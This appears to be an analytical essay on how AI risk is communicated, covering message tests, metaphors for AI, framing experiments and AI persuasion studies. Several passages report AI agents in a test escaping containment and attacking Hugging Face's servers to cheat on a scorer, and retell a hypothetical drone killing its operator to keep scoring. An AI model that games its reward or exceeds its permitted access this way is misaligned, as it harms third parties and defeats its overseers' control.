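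Astral Codex Ten's second post criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating mild damage as a reason to relax, and compares this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison is vivid, and it assumes that AI incidents will get worse, as the weather does when a hurricane approaches. One reason to expect this is that the models are becoming more capable. But the damage at Hugging Face was limited mainly because the agents were looking for information about a scorer. An agent with the same abilities and a different task could have done more harm.

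### The dial tests

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk just before and after it added the incident to its script. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction to each line as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, tested in late July and in August.

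The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with what it calls an "easy-to-understand narrative" of the break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says listeners no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

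These were small focus groups for designing messages, and Engagious gives no scores or numbers of participants. It was also looking for a story that would win support for regulation. The effect of the Hugging Face incident can't be isolated, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the line that AI makes people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising, which scored better, and added an admission that the dangers sound like science fiction. That admission alone could have made some sceptics less resistant.

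Even a well-controlled comparison of the two scripts would not show why the story worked. It was more vivid than a list of worried executives, but also better evidence, because it described something that had happened. A researcher could separate these effects by giving one group the facts in the style of a security bulletin and another the same facts as a story. If the bulletin worked nearly as well, most of the story's effect would probably come from the evidence. The listeners' remarks fit either explanation. They brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood.

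In the July groups, people supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Their support therefore did not depend on the story convincing them of catastrophic risk.

### The drone that killed its operator

A similar story spread around the world in 2023, though the events it described never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone with orders to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. In his account, the drone earned points for each target, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to fire, so it killed the operator. When its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator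 used to reach it.

The society published a summary of the talk, and by the start of June newspapers in many countries were running the story. An Air Force spokesperson then denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

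Listeners had some reason to believe the first version, since Hamilton held the relevant job and seemed to be describing a test he knew about. But they also had reasons to wait before accepting it, since he gave no date, system name or results. The story could be true only if somebody had built the operator and the tower into the simulation as things the drone could destroy. And the second half, in which the machine finds a loophole in the new rule, is as neat as a fable.

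After the correction, the story was no longer evidence of anything a system had done. It still illustrated an argument AI researchers had been making for years, that a system rewarded only for hitting targets has a reason to remove anyone who can stop it. Neither the talk nor the correction made that argument stronger or weaker. Listeners were wrong to keep citing the test, but also wrong to conclude that the danger was imaginary because nobody had run it.

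The Hugging Face incident later gave the argument some of the support that the drone story had only seemed to provide. Real agents pursuing a score worked around the restrictions people had placed on them, though they attacked a company's servers rather than the people in charge. Someone who rejected the argument along with the drone story in 2023 would have been less prepared for the July 2026 incident than someone who rejected only the story.

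## Words that make AI a tool or an actor

Hamilton's drone "killed" its operator, and the agents at Hugging Face "cheated". These verbs normally describe people, and a writer who thought of AI as a tool would have avoided them. Describing AI as either a tool or an actor explains something new by comparing it to something familiar. This makes AI easier to understand, but it also brings in conclusions that nobody has argued for.

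Calling AI a tool implies that whoever uses it is responsible for the result, since a tool such as a hammer has no aims. Calling it an agent implies that it has aims and may find its own way to achieve them, and calling it a parrot implies that it talks without understanding what it is saying. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a catalogue by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 such comparisons, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity, along with what each leads policymakers to notice. The phrase "black box", for example, draws attention to how little anyone can see of a system's workings, but makes it easy to forget the human choices behind it. Maas holds that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. The conclusions people draw from it can still be wrong, since the fact that hammers have no aims doesn't settle whether AI agents have any.

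### Terms that steered law and policy

For more than a decade, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to LawAI, this gave the military a larger role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Each comparison has different consequences for whether such weapons are legal.

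A comparison could also decide who pays when a chatbot gives false information. A 1996 US law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If judges treat a chatbot like a search engine, its company may get some of that protection. If they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the company could be liable for what it produces. Here, describing AI as more of an actor would make the company more responsible.

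These histories don't prove that the words caused the policies, because people also choose words to suit the policies they want. Social media firms, for instance, have resisted the label "media companies" and prefer "technology companies". Strong labels can also fail. Campaigns that focused on gruesome injuries helped ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but the same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots".

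A 2011 experiment on crime, which Maas also describes, provides better evidence that a metaphor can change opinions about policy. People who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still chose law enforcement, but the metaphor changed the size of that majority.

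### Metaphors and trust

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each). Only 57 people compared AI to a thief. Human-like metaphors became about a third more common over the period.

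People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Background details, such as age and how often someone used AI, explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The share rose to 21 per cent when Cheng and colleagues added the metaphors and scores for how human-like, warm and competent each one made AI sound.

This is a correlation, and the influence could easily run the other way, or something else could cause both. Someone who thinks AI companies steal from artists might call AI a thief because they already distrust it. A few good experiences with a chatbot could lead a person both to trust it and to call it a friend. Each participant answered once, so the survey can't show whether the metaphor or the trust came first. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't establish causes, but still advise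 companies to choose their metaphors carefully in case these affect how people behave towards AI.

### Experiments on wording

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the words themselves. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky found that readers blamed a Mrs Smith more for a fire if "she toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which 122 students read about "Dr. AI", a program whose medical advice put several people in hospital and led to a death. One version said Dr. AI "made an error" when it recommended a dangerous treatment for colds. The other presented Dr. AI as the company's instrument and said the recommendation "was generated" by it.

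The students then rated how responsible the AI was, from 1 to 100. The averages were almost the same, at 49.9 for the actor version and 49.1 for the instrument version. The paper's main finding is that the actor version increased blame for the AI among students with little experience of AI, but not among those with more (*p* = 0.032). This difference between subgroups only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper also concludes that the actor version reduced blame for the company, but this depends on the statistical model, because the company's average rating was slightly higher in the actor version (72.1 against 69.3).

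In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other participants. Nine months later, a second study with 604 new people also found this effect.

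However, people who saw the companion video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people who saw the tool video. In the American survey, people who called AI a friend tended to trust it more, and the video result is another reason not to conclude that the metaphor increased their trust.

In the second study, participants also answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The videos made no overall difference to how often people accepted Theta's answers, though those who had seen the machine video relied less on answers that contradicted themselves. The videos thus affected what people thought AI was more than how they used it. The companion video suggested that language models might be able to connect with people, so the videos differed in content as well as wording.

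In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tried to change only the wording of published articles about language models and recommendation systems. They wrote two versions of each article. One said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Between January and May 2026, 718 people read seven or eight pages in one style or the other. Another 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. All 815 answered questions about AI before and after reading.

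Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive. Those 12 measures included how responsible people held the AI and its developer for harm, and whether they feared that humans would lose control of AI.

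The Doomsday packet changed some opinions. The Bayes factor was 147,324 in favour of people rating AI's effect on society less positively after reading it, and 37 in favour of a fall in their confidence in safety testing. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how large the change was. The result on society is firmer because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The packet did not clearly increase fear of losing control, although that is one of the main dangers people warn about.

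This is the best available evidence on human-like wording, and it suggests that a text's claims about AI matter more than its use of words like "think". But each person read for only one session, and Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading news. The articles also described AI in general, so the results can't rule out an effect like the one in the Dr. AI study, where the wording described the accident itself.

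### Does human-like language hide the company?

Critics of describing AI in human terms worry about responsibility as well as accuracy. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that writing "AI makes a decision" into law confuses the software's output with somebody's decision to act on it. It recommends that laws use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for AI, and keep "decide" for people and institutions.

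Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the researcher Nanna Inie make a similar case in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They object to phrases like "the model creates realistic video" because they leave out the people who build and use the model. They would rather discuss what a system is good for than what it is good at. They also quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood.

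People blame AI systems, but how much depends heavily on what the system does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI hacked into bank accounts. The readers rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
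|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

When the AI only followed orders, as a tool would, people mostly blamed the user. Calling AI a tool may therefore also protect the company that built it, by making the user look responsible. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. People thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They could evidently blame an AI system without excusing the company behind it, at least when they were told who the company was and what it had done wrong.

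Courts have to divide the blame, which makes the critics' worry more serious. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidents involving AI. About 36 per cent gave some of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. One juror had first given 15 per cent to the AI, 40 to the company that deployed it, 35 to the user and 10 to the victim. The second time, the juror gave 30 per cent to the company, 45 to the user and 25 to the victim.

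In 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both. Jurors had often scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27 per cent of cases the victim or the user received more than that would explain. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording, and jurors who thought of AI as more human-like were at most slightly more likely to blame it. The study therefore shows what can happen once people blame an AI, but it doesn't show that verbs like "decide" make them do so.

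The law can also treat an AI as an actor and still make the company pay, just as it makes employers pay for what their employees do. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two, which brought the employer's share to 64 per cent, past the 60 per cent threshold at which it could be required to pay the other defendants' shares too.

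### "The model cheated on the test"

People who defend agent-like language say that it helps them predict what AI systems will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that the easiest way to guess a chess program's next move is to suppose that it is trying to win, which doesn't require believing that it has feelings.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They therefore recommend reasoning about the assistant in human terms. Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, *The persona selection model*, reports that the company's model Claude once told staff it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. A character learned from human writing might well say this, though it would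 be surprising from a tool.

The idea also helps to explain why training a model to cheat led to bad behaviour elsewhere, but not when the training instructions asked for the cheating. A character who cheats when asked isn't dishonest, so the model had no dishonest character to learn. Anthropic has a commercial interest in an assistant with an appealing character. Its researchers aren't sure that the idea will hold as companies do more of the later training.

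The critics are right that "the model cheated on the test", a common summary of the Hugging Face incident, leaves out OpenAI, which ran the test and failed to contain it. But the verb doesn't cause that omission. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) names the company in its headline and then says that the model broke out to cheat. The headline *To ace a hacking test, AI broke out and hacked a real company* (Toohey, 2026) gives the same motive but doesn't name OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI blames "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This phrase avoids the word "cheat" but still makes the models the actors and leaves out the company.

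A writer who treats the model as a tool might say "OpenAI's software malfunctioned during a test." This names the company but suggests a random fault that engineers could find and fix. "OpenAI used a model to attack Hugging Face" would be worse, because nobody at OpenAI chose the target. "Cheated" suggests that the system was pursuing a score by forbidden means. A reader would then expect it to look for another way if the first were blocked, and would be wary of its scores on other tests.

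That is a better guide to systems that act over many steps, and it fits some of the agents' written comments that the attack was out of bounds. It is still imperfect, because these agents continued after they had the answers. The word may also make readers imagine guilt or a grudge, for which there is no good evidence.

The sentence "OpenAI's models cheated on a test that the company had failed to contain" meets the critics' main objection and keeps the useful prediction. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of verb would make little immediate difference to readers' general views of AI. Naming the company might have more effect on whom readers blame, but none of these experiments compared reports with and without the company's name.

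## Messages about AI risk tested on the public

Warnings about AI can change people's opinions even where the choice of verb doesn't, as Hou and colleagues found. Other researchers have measured how much such warnings change opinions, and whether hearing about extinction makes people worry less about the harm AI is already doing.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who quotes them in *Big bang, low bar*, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece a week later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, regards the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The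 philosopher David Thorstad argues that the companies use the story to look responsible, and so face less pressure to fix the harms they cause now.

If the argument is right about ordinary people, those who hear about extinction should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some people read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

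The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Most ratings of present harms rose slightly too:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Month | Change from control | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
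| AI's capability of causing them | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *p*-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

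The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly misses the threshold and is the only result that supports the critics. But the June experiment was larger, and its participants each answered questions about every kind of harm instead of one chosen at random. June's unadjusted *p*-value (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

Because the control group read nothing, the experiments can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading any alarming news about AI. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed likelihood with severity, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that people thought the problem was more likely.

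A larger gap lies between these ratings and what the critics fear. People can rate both extinction and job losses as serious, but a newspaper has only one front page and a research funder has only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Hoes makes a more careful claim than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She doesn't seem to have wanted to defend the extinction story. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out with some irritation that she called it "sci-fi doom" when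 she announced the paper.

Gebru and Thorstad could therefore be right about companies and governments, but the evidence is against the simpler claim that readers who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or lost jobs.

### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls from 2024 that tested arguments for AI risk rather than headlines, which give no argument for the danger. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or largely disempower it. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

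In the main poll, of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average estimate started at 24 per cent and rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fourteen. Some of the movement was surely noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because selecting the same number twice is hard.

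In the first poll, which listed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

Forty people is a very small sample, but chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about once in eighty tries. The reason the counterarguments had such an effect is less clear. They may have been good arguments, they may have worked because people read them last, or people may find it reassuring that any objection exists. One reader suggested following each objection with a reply, which would help distinguish these explanations. People usually hear objections in public debate, so an experiment that presents only one side may exaggerate the effect the same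 message would have there.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because people who warn about AI often cite experts. A second reader offered a good explanation. The argument included 5 per cent as an example of the substantial chance that experts give extinction, but half of the participants had started at 11 per cent or more. Anyone in that half who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate.

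Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, found a larger change with longer material. In ten surveys of 50 people each, Americans and Dutch people read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. But there was no control group, and people who answer the same question just before and just after a warning can easily guess how the researcher hopes their answer will change. Georgiadis worked with the Existential Risk Observatory, which aims to raise public awareness of such dangers.

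### The argument about music

AI Impacts included a decoy among the eleven arguments in its main poll. It introduced the decoy, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the decoy's only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling argument.

Raters scored arguments that support their conclusion barely higher than those that don't, so their ratings of "compelling" must have measured something other than how well an argument supports its conclusion.

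Participants may have rated the premise and ignored the missing step. The claim that AI will make a lot of music is quite believable, and someone who agrees with every sentence of an argument may call it compelling without checking what follows from it. Ease of understanding could also have affected the ratings, since a claim about music is easier to follow than one about the goals of future machines. This is a guess, because AI Impacts didn't measure how easy the arguments were to understand.

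These results don't show that people can't reason about AI at all. Every argument's average rating was between 2 and 3 out of 5, so the decoy may have matched the real arguments because none of them impressed readers much. Each argument also had only about 45 readers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, each average would be uncertain by about 0.35 points either way, which is enough to change the ranking. The decoy was also the third worst at raising estimates of the danger, so some people may have rated it compelling but sensibly not let it change their minds.

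The two measures also diverged in other answers. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. Researchers who want to know whether a message changes beliefs should ask about those beliefs, and those who ask how compelling it is should include a decoy. The same caution applies to Engagious' dial tests.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to get people to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling in each set.

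Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They came last or second last in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages because people can't rate everything highly, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how well any message works. The 18 messages would still be ranked from first to last if all of them were persuasive or none were. Nor did the study test whether people would sign a real petition after reading a single message. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The best-scoring theme might therefore mobilise fewer people than its score suggests.

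Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, people would have picked messages on the theme as the best about as often as the worst. The themes with the lowest scores could also have scored badly because one message happened to do poorly.

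Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of the danger. The survey didn't test these explanations against a simpler one, that many people think extinction is unlikely.

All four work in campaigning or policy and wanted to find messages that would build public demand for AI rules. They take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. They propose building support with messages about jobs and children instead. If campaigners follow this advice, the public will hear most about the dangers that move people most, which aren't necessarily the largest or the best supported by evidence.

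### Fear and hope

A master's dissertation from Oxford comes closer to testing tone. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes how the study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most. After reading it, 9 per cent of people rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found this article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

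All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, though the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The frightening article most increased support for a six-month pause in AI development. A pause makes sense mainly to people who think the danger is close, while an agency also has to seem likely to work. These results are therefore what one would expect if people judge a risk and decide whether to support a policy in separate steps.

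The hopeful article described efforts to reduce the danger, so the articles differed in content as well as tone. The study also used only one article of each kind, so any quirk of an article would look like an effect of its tone. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI specialists, each of whom read one of four passages. One was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another, from the magazine *WIRED*, was about AI misuse but didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. The specialists' views barely changed, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects.

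Field's result rules out very little, because only 87 people reached the final questions, or about 22 for each passage. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the average effect of vividness that Blondé and Girandola found. Specialists may still resist a good story, and one of them did complain of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

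### An hour with an author

People at a public talk hear much more than one short message. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and prompting him to explain his case. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

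About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who had heard least about the subject moved most:

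| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

The audience was already far more worried than most people. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5, though that question didn't ask them to assume that companies could carry on unimpeded. People who choose to attend a weekday evening talk about human extinction are not typical voters. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even though their answers were anonymous.

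Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as if moves up and down were equally likely. This is strong evidence that the change was not random, but without a control group it doesn't identify the cause. A similar audience might have moved just as far in the other direction after an hour with a confident sceptic. The two researchers also ran the event they studied, and one of them was its speaker.

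Average confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people with little earlier familiarity gained 0.80. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had learned something and felt clearer about it. They may well be right, and newcomers should move further than people who have heard the arguments before. But listening to one case for an hour also makes it familiar and easy to follow, which could raise confidence by itself. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't ask about the arguments themselves, such as which objections Kestin raised and how well Soares answered them.

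### Style or information

Nobody has tested whether the Harvard audience responded to what Soares said or to how he said it. The best evidence comes from ordinary politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model followed one of eight strategies chosen at random.

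Models told only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points. Those told to focus on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points, more than those given any other strategy, including storytelling. Two well-known techniques did worse than no strategy: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about the listener's experience. Tailoring the message to the person added less than half a point.

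Strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, with each extra claim worth about 0.3 points. But the extra claims were less often true. When told to use information, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. Across all conditions, a typical conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22 claims, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate.

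The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed for more facts presumably runs short of accurate ones and adds false ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people who argue professionally or competitively. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and had time to prepare. Of these debaters, 43 returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. Another group of participants talked to an AI whose messages were limited to human length and speed.

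| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | about 37 | 13.9 |

The debaters' numbers of claims follow from the increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report after coaching, of 1.6 claims or 54 per cent.

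These results suggest that easy reading is not the main source of persuasion. A 294-word message full of facts persuaded people more than a 54-word one, even though it takes more effort to read. Human persuaders who relied mostly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

The number of claims isn't the whole explanation either. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded people no better, so the debaters must have been more persuasive per claim. The effect of the number of claims is also hard to separate from the effects of message length and speed, because restricting the AI reduced all three.

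Fluency may still matter in ways these experiments couldn't detect. Language models write smoothly whatever strategy they follow, so the messages differed in how much information they contained, but nearly all were easy to read. To measure the effect of fluency, a researcher would have to show people the same claims in clear and in clumsy prose.

People persuaded by information are not necessarily persuaded by good reasons. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (*r* = 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person cares about, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If people do the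 last of these, they are using quantity as a shortcut to judging truth, much as they use ease of processing. Quantity is no safer a guide than ease in a debate about AI, where a speaker with thirty half-checked claims could beat one with four careful ones.

Other experiments suggest that making an argument at all matters more than how it is delivered. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to argue with about 3,700 Americans over immigration and over teachers' political views in the classroom. One generic message changed attitudes about as much as a tailored message or a six-turn conversation, with average effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 points. That conflicts with the British study of 2025, in which conversations persuaded people 41 to 52 per cent more than a single written message. The American topics were more divisive, which may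 be why conversation added less.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. People were also paid to have these conversations. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, which could address its subject only when it came up, barely changed opinions.

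None of these conversations was designed to test warnings about AI. If the results carry over, the Harvard event was more likely to change minds than the book's title, because it gave people an hour of claims and answers. The results would also explain why Engagious' listeners responded better to an account of an actual break-in than to the names of three worried executives. But a year later, most people in either audience might hold roughly the views they started with.

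### Messages that dismiss the danger

Almost all of this research tests warnings. No published experiment seems to have used a control group to test how dismissals like Vance's "just not gonna happen" or Ng's comparison with Mars affect the public's beliefs about the danger.

The closest available sources don't test the effect of a dismissive claim. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about AI's benefits, but the text didn't deny the dangers, and a person can believe both that AI will cure diseases and that it may kill everyone. Johanna's hopeful article accepted that the risk was real. Field found that 35 per cent of the specialists surveyed agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", but this measured an opinion they already held. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects dismissive arguments, such as that films have taught people to fear AI or that the fear comes from men anxious about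 their status, but doesn't test whether they persuade anyone.

The estimates of the 40 people in AI Impacts' first poll mostly fell when counterarguments followed the argument. If a larger experiment found the same, it might be easier to reassure people than to alarm them, and one sentence of objection might be enough to undo a paragraph of warning. But those 40 people read both sides, and reassurance on its own could have quite a different effect.

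This gap in the evidence exists because several of these studies come from people who worry about extinction and want to know how to tell others, while companies and lobbyists who want to calm the public have little reason to publish the results of any message tests they run.

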